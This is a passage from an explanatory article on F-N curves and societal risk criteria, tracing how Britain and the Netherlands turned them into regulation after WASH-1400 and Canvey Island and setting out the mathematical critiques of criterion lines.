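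Later American studies produced both higher and lower estimates than WASH-1400. In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories calculated the peak early deaths from a severe release at each site. CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, reproduces Sandia's figures, which include 19,000 early deaths for the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, almost six times WASH-1400's maximum. These figures assume that the release has already happened and that the weather is the worst possible, so they have no frequency and can't be placed on an F-N curve.

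Some uncertainties grew in later work. WASH-1400 had estimated a chance of between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ that a steam explosion would break open the containment once the core had melted. A later analysis described by the NRC gave a range from about zero to about one and warned against treating its middle value of 10⁻⁴ as a best estimate. In 1990 the NRC published a successor to WASH-1400 covering five plants. Because the first study's peer review had been weak, the NRC had appointed a committee of American and foreign experts to examine the successor's draft.

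The most recent of these studies is more reassuring. Atomic Insights' *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes the NRC's detailed reanalysis of selected accident scenarios at the Peach Bottom and Surry plants. In 1982, Sandia had estimated that a severe release would cause 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry. The reanalysis found almost no risk of early death and put the risk of fatal cancer thousands of times below the NRC's safety goal. But these results cover only the selected scenarios, so they cannot replace a curve meant to cover every accident.

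## How did Britain and the Netherlands turn F-N curves into regulation?

WASH-1400 left society to decide how much risk was acceptable. British and Dutch officials could not postpone that decision, because people already lived beside refineries, gas terminals and chemical works. Both countries developed a criterion line for F-N curves. The British based theirs on a decision ministers had already made about one place, Canvey Island. The Dutch adopted theirs as national policy, then found that it did not fit their main airport or their flood defences. The line is not now a legally binding limit for plants in either country.

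### Canvey Island

Canvey Island lies in the Thames estuary, east of London. In the 1970s about 33,000 people lived there, close to a British Gas methane terminal and two tank farms, with refineries and a fertiliser plant on the mainland nearby. Two companies had permission to build more refineries. The only two roads off the island met at a single roundabout, as the local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, told the Commons (Hansard, 1978).

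In 1975 the inspector at a public inquiry recommended withdrawing permission for one of the refineries, and an assessor suggested studying all the area's hazards together. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, took on the study. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, where Farmer had developed his line, did most of the technical work. In a written answer in Hansard (1978), the employment secretary called the study the first such inquiry in the country and probably in the world.

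The analysts estimated the risks from the plants as they were, and again assuming the owners carried out a list of improvements. Dunster, HSE's deputy director general, gives the main results in *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk*.

| Plants at Canvey | Individual risk of death (per million per year) | Accidents killing more than 1,500 people (per million years) |
|---|---|---|
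| Existing, before improvements | 530 | 1,700 |
| Existing, improved | 130 | 300 |
| Existing and proposed, before improvements | 920 | 2,910 |
| Existing and proposed, improved | 140 | 400 |

Before the improvements, the analysts expected an accident with more than 1,500 deaths about once in 590 years. Their estimates tended to be pessimistic, but Dunster thought it hard to argue that they had overstated either the frequencies or the casualties by more than a factor of ten.

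HSE concluded that the existing risks had to be reduced and that, once they were, the new refineries would not add enough risk to justify refusing them. Braine called this a "lunatic conclusion" because his constituents had just learned that they were in serious danger and that the danger could be reduced, yet HSE was willing to accept two more hazards.

The two sides were using different baselines. The worst accidents would be about a quarter as frequent in the improved area with the new refineries as in the area the analysts found, but a third more frequent than in the improved area without the refineries. The refineries would raise individual risk by about 8%, from 130 to 140 in a million, so anyone who looked only at individual risk would have missed most of the risk they added.

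Braine also complained that HSE had averaged the risk over an area nine miles long, even though a family next door to the gas terminal faced a far greater risk than one two miles away. The minister replied that the team had assessed five separate parts of the island, all fairly close to the installations. An F-N curve could not have settled this argument, because it shows how many people could be killed and how often, but not where they live.

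British Gas soon agreed to empty a pipeline carrying liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). HSE began talks with the other firms about larger containment walls around their tanks and urged the port authority to enforce the ship speed limit. One of the two companies dropped its refinery for commercial reasons. In April 1980 HSE served three enforcement notices on the methane terminal. The last required extra precautions at the above-ground tanks, according to Hansard (1981). A later answer in Hansard (1981) mentions one prosecution since the report came out.

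Critics had attacked both the study's methods and the size of the risks, so HSE commissioned a second report, which appeared in 1981. GlobalSpec's summary of *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, describes the second report's estimates as "rather lower".

Meanwhile the inquiry into the remaining refinery had reopened. The inspector broadly accepted HSE's estimates and agreed that the refinery would add comparatively little risk. But he thought it wrong for the methane terminal to stay so close to people's homes unless somebody could install a foolproof device to protect them. He objected to the consequences of an accident, so a lower frequency would not have satisfied him. In March 1981 the environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, ordered a full inquiry into the terminal and deferred his decision on the refinery (Hansard, 1981).

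### From one place to a national line

HSE had no numerical criteria for acceptable risk when Dunster was writing, and judged each case separately. It later drew its criteria from Canvey. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains that Parliament had discussed the Canvey reports and that ministers had judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE took this as evidence of what society was prepared to tolerate.

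That reading is generous, because most of the plants were there before anyone calculated the risk, and closing them would have been expensive. About a thousand residents had rejected HSE's conclusions at a public meeting, according to Braine, and the inspector did not think the terminal tolerable where it was. Canvey shows what ministers would tolerate at an existing site of national importance, but it is weaker evidence of what the public would accept elsewhere.

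The first general line came from a 1991 study of dangerous goods on roads, on railways and in ports, by the government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances. HSE describes it in the 1992 edition of *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which ONR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, now publishes. From the second Canvey report the committee took a single point, 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Through it they drew a line with a slope of −1:

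F(N) = 0.1 / N

The line's slope gave no extra weight to large accidents. They called the line the local intolerability line and applied it to any one port or any one major road or rail route, so that nobody living near a route would face a higher societal risk than the people of Canvey. A second line, a thousand times lower, marked negligible risk.

A small port could stay well under the Canvey line and still have a high risk for the tonnage it handled. The committee therefore added a "scrutiny level", which scales the Canvey risk by the tonnage of dangerous goods. A port that handled a tenth of Canvey's tonnage would have a scrutiny level of 1 in 50,000 a year at 500 deaths. If its estimated risk came close to that level, the port was about as dangerous per tonne as Canvey, and someone should check whether it had taken all reasonable precautions. For a port busier than Canvey, the scrutiny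 level would be above the intolerability line, so only the intolerability line mattered. The committee also calculated a scrutiny level for the whole country but could not decide whether a risk above it was intolerable. HSE itself called the link between the Canvey benchmark and the national road and rail risks "rather tenuous".

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE kept the frequency and changed the death toll. An accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of −1, that gives

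F(N) = 0.01 / N

which is ten times stricter than the 1991 line, although HSE traces both to Canvey. The 1992 document adds a third version, in a table that puts the chance of an "event at Canvey Island complex" causing at least 1,500 deaths or serious injuries at 1 in 5,000. That would agree with the 1991 point if about one casualty in three died.

Part of the tenfold gap may come from what each line covers. The 1991 line limits the risk to a community from everything at a port. The 2001 criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", which HSE defines as, for example, everything that one company controls within a site boundary, or one pipeline. If ten companies on neighbouring sites each had an F-N curve exactly on the 2001 line, their combined curve would follow the 1991 line. As with Farmer's line, dividing up the risk makes the test easier to pass. Here the risk is divided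 by company ownership, although people living nearby face the combined risk whoever owns the sites.

HSE also limited the criterion to major industrial installations and warned that it might not be valid for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a British plant falls below the line, its owner is legally required to adopt further safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

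HSE pictures this as a triangle with three regions. Risks at the top are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Risks in the middle are tolerable only if they are ALARP. Risks at the bottom are broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not usually ask for more to be done. For individual risk, HSE puts the upper boundary at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million a year for both. On the figures in the first Canvey report, even the improved plants exposed residents to a risk above the upper boundary for the public.

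HSE says that these upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and because public concern often matters more than the number. For example, after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government licensed the companies that ran such trips, even though the historical death rate was low. It would normally require licences only for something like explosives storage. HSE calls the boundaries "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", but according to Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, companies widely use the 2001 document to decide where the boundaries lie.

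HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, gave inspectors more detail. COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which cover sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. In the guidance, HSE assumed that the 2001 point lay on a line with a slope of −1. HSE also told inspectors how to turn the line back into a single number, since a full F-N curve took more time and skill than many operators would pay for.

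One such number was a weighted risk integral:

RI = Σ f(N) × N¹·⁴

Here f(N) is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people. With an exponent of 1, the formula would give expected deaths. With an exponent of 1.4, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 631, and one that kills 1,000 counts as about 15,800. The larger accident therefore counts as much as 25 of the smaller ones, rather than the ten it would equal in expected deaths.

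The guidance put the upper boundary at an integral of about 500,000, or 75,000 in expected deaths. These look like absurdly large numbers, but they make sense if the frequencies are per million years. Suppose a site's curve follows the 2001 line from one death to 1,000. Its expected deaths are then

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 a year

or 75,000 per million years. The weighted integral for the same curve comes to about 520,000, close to HSE's rounded figure.

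The lower boundary shows how much such a number depends on where the curve stops. HSE assumed that the lower line lay a hundred times below the upper one, but its figures for the lower line, 520 for expected deaths and 2,000 for the weighted integral, are about 144 and 250 times lower than those for the upper line. Both figures fit a line that ends at 100 deaths instead of 1,000. Leaving out the larger accidents reduces the weighted integral more because it gives them extra weight.

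HSE then lost confidence in the weighting. Researchers had questioned using an explicit formula for aversion to large accidents, and in the guidance HSE told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths. On chemical sites, HSE had therefore moved from a curve to a weighted number and then to the unweighted average. It also stated that it would not enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Companies were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones might come when they replaced old plant.

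Land-use planning used a different method. When a council asked about new housing near a hazardous site, HSE looked mainly at the yearly chance that a resident would receive a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, enough to kill vulnerable people and badly distress most others. It generally advised against significant housing where that chance was above 10 in a million, and raised no safety objection where it was below one in a million. This method suited supermarkets poorly, because each shopper is there only briefly but an accident could kill hundreds. HSE therefore treated 100 shoppers at peak times like ten houses.

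By 1992 HSE had assessed more than 5,000 such cases in detail. It acknowledged that each development added very little to national risk, but together they would add a good deal if nobody controlled them. It later consulted on considering societal risk explicitly around these sites. HSE's *Societal Risk*, a briefing for its expert advisers, set out technical issues the advisers would have to resolve first.

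### Britain's nuclear sites

In 1979, before the Canvey line existed, nuclear inspectors introduced their own numerical "assessment reference levels", below which they would not ask for a detailed study of further improvements. The levels were meant to keep a small staff from spending its time on risks that were already very low, and Dunster stressed that they were not limits. He also noted that Britain was working to reduce the risk of serious nuclear accidents even where it was already much lower than the risk tolerated in most other industries. He thought this policy reflected what people considered proper, which made it "expedient but not necessarily right".

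Connor, in *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, reports HSE's estimate that 20 to 50 modern reactors would together have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the installations at Canvey. If that chance is 1 in 5,000 a year, each reactor's share is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year. As with WASH-1400's comparison with meteors, the result depends on how many reactors one counts.

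ONR now regulates these sites under its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), last revised in January 2020. The numerical targets come in pairs, which ONR (2017) calls the basic safety level (BSL) and the basic safety objective (BSO). A new facility should at least meet the BSL. Once a facility reaches the stricter BSO, inspectors need not press for further safety improvements, though the owner's ALARP duty continues.

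For accidents, the targets divide radiation doses to people off the site into bands and allow a lower frequency for each higher band. This resembles Farmer's line cut into steps, except that each target applies to the total frequency of all accidents in the band. A separate target covers accidents that kill 100 or more people. Unlike WASH-1400's headline curves, it includes eventual deaths as well as immediate ones. This target is a single point on an F-N curve, so an accident that kills 100 people would count the same as one that kills 10,000.

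These principles are now under review. In the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised an independent panel on how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework, to restore "proportionality". According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR opened a consultation on a new edition in July 2026, partly because a government taskforce had called for guidance that revised the tolerability of risk. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final text.

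### The Dutch line and its exceptions

The Dutch line grew out of policy on LPG in the early 1980s, when the government had to decide how close homes could stand to depots and filling stations. By the end of the decade it had become part of national policy on industrial hazards. Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a comparison from 2009, gives the two facts needed to reconstruct it: accidents killing ten or more people must be rarer than 10⁻⁵ a year, and the line has a slope of −2. Hence

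F(N) = 10⁻³ / N² for N of 10 or more

An accident that kills 100 people may happen at most once in ten million years, and one that kills 1,000 at most once in a billion. Flanders used the same slope of −2 but allowed ten times the frequency. Whether this slope expresses a coherent attitude to large accidents is disputed.

Schiphol airport shows how badly the line fits some hazards. In October 1992 a cargo jet that had taken off from Schiphol crashed into a block of flats in Amsterdam, killing four people on board and 39 on the ground. The line allows an accident that kills 39 or more people about once in 1.5 million years. The airport was less than 80 years old in 1992, so if it had met the line, the chance of such a crash by then would have been about one in 20,000. One crash is poor evidence for an exact frequency, but a busy airport beside a large city is unlikely ever to come close to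 meeting the line. The government kept the airport open and did not hold it to the standard for chemical plants.

The line also fits floods poorly. Braine told the Commons that the flood of 1953 had killed 53 people on Canvey, and the same storm killed more than 1,800 in the Netherlands. The line would allow a disaster as large as the Dutch one only about once in three billion years. It was meant for a single installation, so a whole coastline shouldn't be expected to meet it, but even one stretch of dike can protect many thousands of people. Since 2017 Dutch law has set a maximum yearly probability of failure for each stretch of flood defence. The government aimed to keep everyone's individual risk behind the defences at or below 10⁻⁵ a year, and set stricter limits where a flood would do great economic damage or could kill large groups.

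For industrial sites, the government kept the line's numbers but stopped treating it as a limit and called it an "orientation value". Under a 2004 decree, an authority could approve a plant or a housing scheme that exceeded the line, but it had to justify the decision and explain what it had done to reduce the risk and whether the emergency services could cope. The individual risk limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for homes remained binding.

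The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, further reduced the role of the F-N curve. Municipalities now work with "attention areas" around hazardous sites and transport routes, where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could harm people even indoors. They must consider group risk when they plan for such an area, but no national F-N line determines their decision. They can account for group risk by keeping buildings out or requiring protective measures.

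### One plant against both lines

Suppose a chlorine store has two possible accidents. One would kill 12 people and has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The other would kill 100 and has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The store's F-N curve is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁶ up to 12 deaths and 2 × 10⁻⁶ from there to 100.

| Deaths (N) | The store's F | British line of 2001, slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
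| 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

The store easily passes the British test, because its curve is a hundred times below the limit at 50 deaths, where HSE fixed its point. The curve only just meets the Dutch line at 12 deaths and crosses it at about 22. At 100 deaths, the accident is 20 times as frequent as the Dutch line allows.

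The slope explains only part of the difference. The Dutch line starts at ten deaths, where it is already a hundred times lower than the British one, and its steeper slope increases the gap to a thousandfold at 100 deaths. With a slope of −1 from the same starting point, the Dutch limit at 100 deaths would have been 10⁻⁶, and the store would still have exceeded it by a factor of two.

In Britain the owner would still have to look for improvements. At 100 deaths the store lies slightly above the "broadly acceptable" boundary, which HSE's withdrawn guidance set a hundred times below the upper line. Suppose a new valve would prevent the larger accident for the store's remaining 25 years. It would prevent 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 100 × 25, or 0.005, expected deaths. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £8,250. The guidance mentions ten as a suggested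 upper limit for the ratio of costs to benefits. On that basis the owner should fit the valve if it costs £5,000 and could refuse if it costs £100,000. In between, the answer depends on the ratio used, which HSE never fixed precisely.

Under the Dutch rules of 2004, failing the test would not have closed the store either, but the authority would have had to explain why it accepted the excess risk. In practice, both countries would have asked what else could reasonably be done, even though a comparison of the two lines alone would make the Netherlands look up to a thousand times stricter about such a store.

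### Different laws, similar results

*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compares how Britain and the Netherlands regulate major industrial hazards. Their legal and historical contexts differ widely, and Ale warned that criteria with the same numerical value do not necessarily mean the same thing in both countries. British law starts from a general duty to do what is reasonable and uses numbers as a guide to that duty, while Dutch regulators write numbers into the rules. Ale was therefore surprised that the two countries end up with very similar land use and levels of risk.

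Limits on individual risk probably explain much of the similarity. The Danish EPA found that the countries it reviewed agreed on a limit of about 10⁻⁶ a year for the general public, and that both Britain and the Netherlands let small, less vulnerable groups face up to 10⁻⁵. Such limits keep most housing away from the most dangerous ground, whatever the F-N curve. The Danish EPA listed only Flanders and the Netherlands as having criteria for societal risk. It did not count HSE's point at 50 deaths, presumably because British planning advice did not use it.

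The two countries also calculate risk differently, so the same store could have a different curve in each. Since 2008 Dutch companies have had to use one software package with standard failure rates. According to the Danish EPA, the Dutch consider comparable results more important than correct ones. But extra safety equipment does not lower a company's calculated risk, so companies have no incentive to install it. In Britain, HSE did the planning calculations itself and could adjust the standard failure rates to reflect what its inspectors found on the site.

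Some other industries have moved in the same direction as the two governments. In *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Spouge and Skjong (2015) reviewed the criteria used in shipping and seven other fields. They suggested that shipping regulators could follow regulators of onshore chemical plants and treat their F-N criteria as guidelines that encourage companies to reduce the risk of catastrophe, rather than as rigid rules about what is acceptable.

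## Does a steeper criterion line express a coherent dislike of large accidents?

The Dutch criterion line has a slope of −2 and the British one −1, and many people take this to mean that Dutch policy is more averse to large accidents. Farmer chose a slope of −1.5 to express the same aversion. The case for a steep line is that one accident with 100 deaths does more harm than 100 accidents with one death each. A large accident shocks the public, who may turn against a whole industry, and it can overwhelm hospitals and fire services that would cope with one casualty at a time. It may also force a town to evacuate, or lead a government to close similar plants elsewhere.

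Some of this harm should already be counted in the death toll. Having only minimal hospital treatment would roughly triple the early deaths in the accidents WASH-1400 analyzed. An analyst can include those deaths in N, but using a steeper line as well would count them twice.

In *Criteria for Decisions on Acceptability of Major Fire and Explosion Hazards*, Rasbash concluded that statistics on fatal fires show an "aversion factor against catastrophe". But these statistics may be weak evidence of what society prefers, since fires that kill hundreds are rare partly because few buildings hold hundreds of people.

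Evans and Verlander (1997) object to criterion lines of any slope. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, they argue that these lines can lead to unreasonable or inconsistent conclusions, and that regulators should minimise average harm instead.

### A test that depends on one point

A plant passes if its F-N curve is on or below the line at every number of deaths. The result therefore depends on a single quantity, the largest ratio between the curve F(N) and the limit C(N):

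v = max F(N) / C(N)

The plant passes if v is at most 1. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, call v the "intolerability measure". Choosing the plant with the smallest v is a minimax rule, which minimises the worst ratio and ignores the rest of the curve.

Take the line F(N) = 10⁻²/N and a "mixed" plant whose curve touches it at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Subtracting each value of F from the one before gives the frequency of each kind of accident: 9 × 10⁻³ a year for one death, 9 × 10⁻⁴ for ten, 9 × 10⁻⁵ for 100 and 10⁻⁵ for 1,000. The expected deaths are

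0.009 + 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.01 = 0.037 a year

and the plant passes. Now take a plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The limit at 100 deaths is 10⁻⁴, so this plant fails, though its expected deaths are only 0.012 a year.

A dislike of large accidents does not explain the line's ranking of the two plants. If deaths are squared, so that an accident that kills 100 people counts as 10,000, the plant that fails the criterion is about nine times better than the mixed plant, which can kill 1,000. It is also better if deaths are raised to any other positive power. A regulator would need a much odder attitude to defend the line's ranking, such as treating all accidents with more than 50 deaths as equally bad and ignoring the rest.

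### Two failures that average to a pass

The inconsistency appears when nobody knows which of two plants they have. Suppose a design fault could take either of two forms that the engineers consider equally likely. One form would make the plant the 100-death plant just described. The other would make it a plant whose only accident kills ten people, at a frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻³ a year. That plant also fails, because the limit at ten deaths is 10⁻³ a year.

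The analyst averages the two curves to draw one for the uncertain plant. At ten deaths the average is 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and at 100 deaths it is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Both values are well below the line, so the uncertain plant passes.

| Plant | v | Result | Expected deaths a year | Expected squared deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1.0 | Pass | 0.037 | 11 |
| 100-death | 1.2 | Fail | 0.012 | 1.2 |
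| 10-death | 1.2 | Fail | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| Coin toss between the 100-death and 10-death plants | 0.66 | Pass | 0.012 | 0.66 |

An inspection that identified the fault would turn the pass into a fail whatever it found, so the owner has a reason not to inspect. The average passes because each plant exceeds the limit at a different number of deaths. At 100 deaths, for instance, the 10-death plant contributes nothing, so the average is half of what the 100-death plant alone would give.

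This breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which states that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a gamble between X and a third option Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds. Suppose the owner gets plant T, which the regulator only just tolerates, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Under the axiom, replacing T with the 100-death plant on heads makes the gamble worse, and replacing T with the 10-death plant on tails makes it worse again. This gives the coin toss between the two failing plants, which must therefore be worse than T and should fail.

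Criterion lines violate a property economists call "betweenness", which requires that a gamble between two options is never better than both or worse than both. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2007) rely on this property in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* to measure how people trade one risk of death against another. The violation occurs only when a gamble between two failing plants passes. A gamble between two passing plants always passes, because the average of two curves below a line is also below it.

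The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it, so a regulator might argue that the theory demands too much. The more permissive rank-dependent utility theory lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes and requires independence only between gambles that rank the possible states of the world in the same order. But Abrahamsen and Aven's *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making* (2008) shows that using risk acceptance criteria can violate even this weaker axiom. The owner's reason to avoid an inspection is also a practical fault, whichever theory one prefers.

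### One site or two

A limit that applies to each site, such as HSE's 2001 criterion, becomes easier to meet when companies split the site between them. Suppose a works has two identical tank farms, and an accident at either would kill 100 people. The combined frequency of these accidents is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, so the works fails. If the owner sells one tank farm to another company, each company has a site with a frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and both sites pass.

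Any per-site limit has this loophole, including a limit on expected deaths. The remedy is to split the allowance when the site is split, so that each half must meet F(N) = 5 × 10⁻³/N. Both tank farms then correctly fail the criterion.

With a criterion line, however, this remedy can produce the opposite error. Suppose another site has one unit that could kill 100 people, at 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and one that could kill ten, at 6 × 10⁻⁴. The site passes when assessed as a whole, but if it is divided in two and each part is given half the allowance, both parts fail. A limit on expected deaths avoids this error because expected deaths add up. Each unit contributes 0.006 a year, which makes 0.012 for the site, so if both parts exceed their shares of the allowance, the whole site exceeds the total.

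Evans and Høj's general test of consistency is that if two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. They take the criterion line 1/N and two systems that lie on it. One has accidents that kill ten people, at a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that kill 100, at 0.01 a year. Against the combined limit of 2/N, the pair has a v of only 0.55 rather than 1, where v is the largest ratio of cumulative frequency to the limit.

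Some regulators have adjusted for the size of the activity, as the British committee on dangerous goods did with its scrutiny level. According to DNV GL, the ship-classification company for which Spouge and Skjong wrote their review, the committee used tonnage as a rough measure of an activity's value to society. The committee saw no fundamental limit on national risk, as long as the benefits were large and no community bore too much of the risk.

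Elsewhere, officials have applied a line designed for one activity to others without any such adjustment. In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, Schaerlaekens (2025), a Flemish government official, complains that Flanders has used its criterion for major chemical sites to judge wind turbines and filling stations that sell hydrogen or LPG. A filling station is thus allowed as much risk as a chemical works. Schaerlaekens defends the use of criteria but thinks each one suits only the kind of activity and the alternatives it was designed for.

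### What the slope measures

For a plant with only one possible accident, the slope does have a clear meaning. The plant passes a line with slope −a if F ≤ C/Nᵃ, or equivalently if

F × Nᵃ ≤ C

This limits the expected harm if the harm from an accident grows as the number of deaths to the power a.

In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj converts this into money, valuing the prevention of one death at 7 million Swiss francs. A slope of −2 implies that an accident with 100 deaths causes about 69 billion francs of harm beyond the value of the lives lost. For 1,000 deaths, the extra harm is nearly 7 trillion francs. With a slope of −3 it would be 7,000 trillion, whereas Høj puts the world's yearly output at under 100 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents and adding them to the analysis instead of representing them by a slope.

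The simple meaning disappears once a plant can have several kinds of accident, since a curve that follows a line with a slope of −1 up to 1,000 deaths has 7.5 times the expected deaths of one that touches it once. A steeper line makes the mismatch worse. With a slope of −2, the natural measure of harm is squared deaths. A single accident on the line contributes C, while a curve that follows the line to 1,000 deaths contributes

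C × Σ (2n − 1)/n² ≈ 13 C

so the line allows a thirteenfold range in the very quantity it is supposed to limit.

The height of the line matters too. A low line with a slope of −1 can be stricter about every plausible disaster than a high line with a slope of −2, so slope alone doesn't determine which of two countries is more cautious.

*Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction* (Bedford, 2013) distinguishes disaster aversion from risk aversion and argues that earlier writers had confused the two. The usual formulas, which raise the number of deaths to a power, include disaster aversion but are risk-neutral. Suppose an accident would kill 100 people. One analyst knows that its frequency is 10⁻⁴ a year. Another thinks it equally likely to be zero or 2 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the average frequency by 100², or by any other fixed weight, gives the same result in both cases, although a risk-averse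 person would prefer the known frequency. Bedford proposes a formula with two parameters, one for each kind of aversion, so that uncertainty about the frequency affects the result.

### Replacing the line with expected disutility

Evans and Verlander's alternative is to choose a disutility function u(N), which states how bad an accident with N deaths is, and then to minimise its expected value:

D = Σ f(N) × u(N)

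Here f(N) is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people. If u(N) = N, D is expected deaths. If u rises faster than N, large accidents get extra weight, so the rule can express a strong dislike of them. The rule avoids both inconsistencies because D for a coin toss is the average of the two values and D for two sites is the sum of their values.

It is hard to agree on u. HSE tried an exponent of 1.4 for chemical sites, then told inspectors to go back to expected deaths. With an exponent of 1, the 100-death and 10-death plants are equally bad. With 1.4 the 100-death plant is 2.5 times worse, and with 2 it is ten times worse, so the choice could decide where a company spends its safety budget. But a regulator who sets the slope of a criterion line makes much the same choice, only less openly. DNV GL counts aversion to catastrophes as one of six principles behind risk criteria, and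 notes that measures against catastrophes may increase the risk from smaller accidents. It thinks politicians, not technical experts, should settle such conflicts.

Few regulators decide by the criterion line alone. British owners must make reasonable improvements even to plants below it, and Dutch authorities could approve a plant above it if they explained why. If the line is only a rough first sort, an error of 7.5 times in expected deaths may be tolerable, given that WASH-1400's reviewers thought a factor of five understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The owner of a wrongly failed plant would then pay for little more than a further study. Wrongly passing a plant is more serious, because if inspectors give their time to plants above the line, they will study the 100-death plant and leave the mixed one, which would kill three times as many people on average. Calculating D as well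 would catch this, using only data already in the curve.

### Should regulators be averse to large accidents at all?

People who care only about their own chance of survival have no reason to fear a shared accident more than separate ones. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, illustrates this with 1,000 people exposed to different hazards that each have one expected death. Each person's risk is the same whether they all independently face a one-in-1,000 chance of death or there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all of them die together, so each should pay the same amount to remove it. There is also a moral argument for neutrality, since money spent to avoid disasters could often save more people elsewhere.

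Aversion to large death tolls can conflict with fairness as well. Linnerooth-Buyer explains a result by Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, with a further hazard in which two of the 1,000 people each face a one-in-two chance of death and the others face none. Squaring the deaths gives this ranking:

| Hazard to a group of 1,000 people | Expected deaths | Expected squared deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Two people each face a 1-in-2 chance of death | 1 | 1.5 |
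| Everyone independently faces a 1-in-1,000 chance | 1 | 2 |
| A 1-in-10 chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 chance | 1 | 11 |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 1 | 1,000 |

Concentrating the danger on two people ranks best because at most two can die, but most people would think it the least fair. Keeney showed that nobody who follows expected utility theory and judges hazards only by the number of deaths can both prefer to spread risk evenly and be averse to large death tolls. Regulators can avoid much of this conflict with a separate limit on individual risk, which would rule out the first hazard.

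Linnerooth-Buyer rejects the conclusion that disliking disasters is irrational. People may object to a large number of deaths, but they may also object to a single event they cannot control deciding everyone's fate. Expected utility theory does not account for the second concern. Neither does an F-N curve, which shows how many people die and how often, but not who had any control over the danger.

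The economics of risk aversion also offers little support for steep lines. *Review of the J-value literature* (Spackman, 2009) examined for HSE a method developed by Philip Thomas and colleagues at City University in London. The J-value is the amount spent on a safety measure divided by the most worth spending on it. Thomas and his colleagues later extended the method to the other costs of accidents, using a utility function in which a given loss matters more the fewer assets an organisation has.

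Spackman recalculates one of their examples, scaled down to a household with £10 million and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing half of it. The expected loss is £5,000. At the level of risk aversion Spackman considers easiest to defend for individuals, removing the risk is worth £8,279, or about 1.7 times the expected loss. A slope of −2 multiplies the weight of each death by 100 in an accident that kills 100 people, although lives and money are different things. Spackman also rejects giving a government department a personal utility function. A large loss can bankrupt a company, but these accidents do not threaten the finances of a developed state, which should therefore go by expected values.

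Spackman says this advice holds only if the estimates are unbiased and include every important consequence. A serious nuclear accident can have profound political and economic effects, so a neutral analysis has to count them. But these effects depend only loosely on the number of people killed, so a steep line captures them badly. Three Mile Island, for example, killed nobody, so it would not have counted against any criterion line for deaths.

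Public reaction is harder to include, because outrage after an accident may differ from what people want after they have had time to think. Spackman reports that people in focus groups would pay about as much to reduce the risk of dying on the railway as on the road. Yet in the early 2000s, British road safety budgets implied a value for preventing a death of about a tenth of the official figure, while rail safety spending appeared to imply a value above it. Shifting money from rail to road would have saved more lives, although train crashes cause ministers far more trouble.

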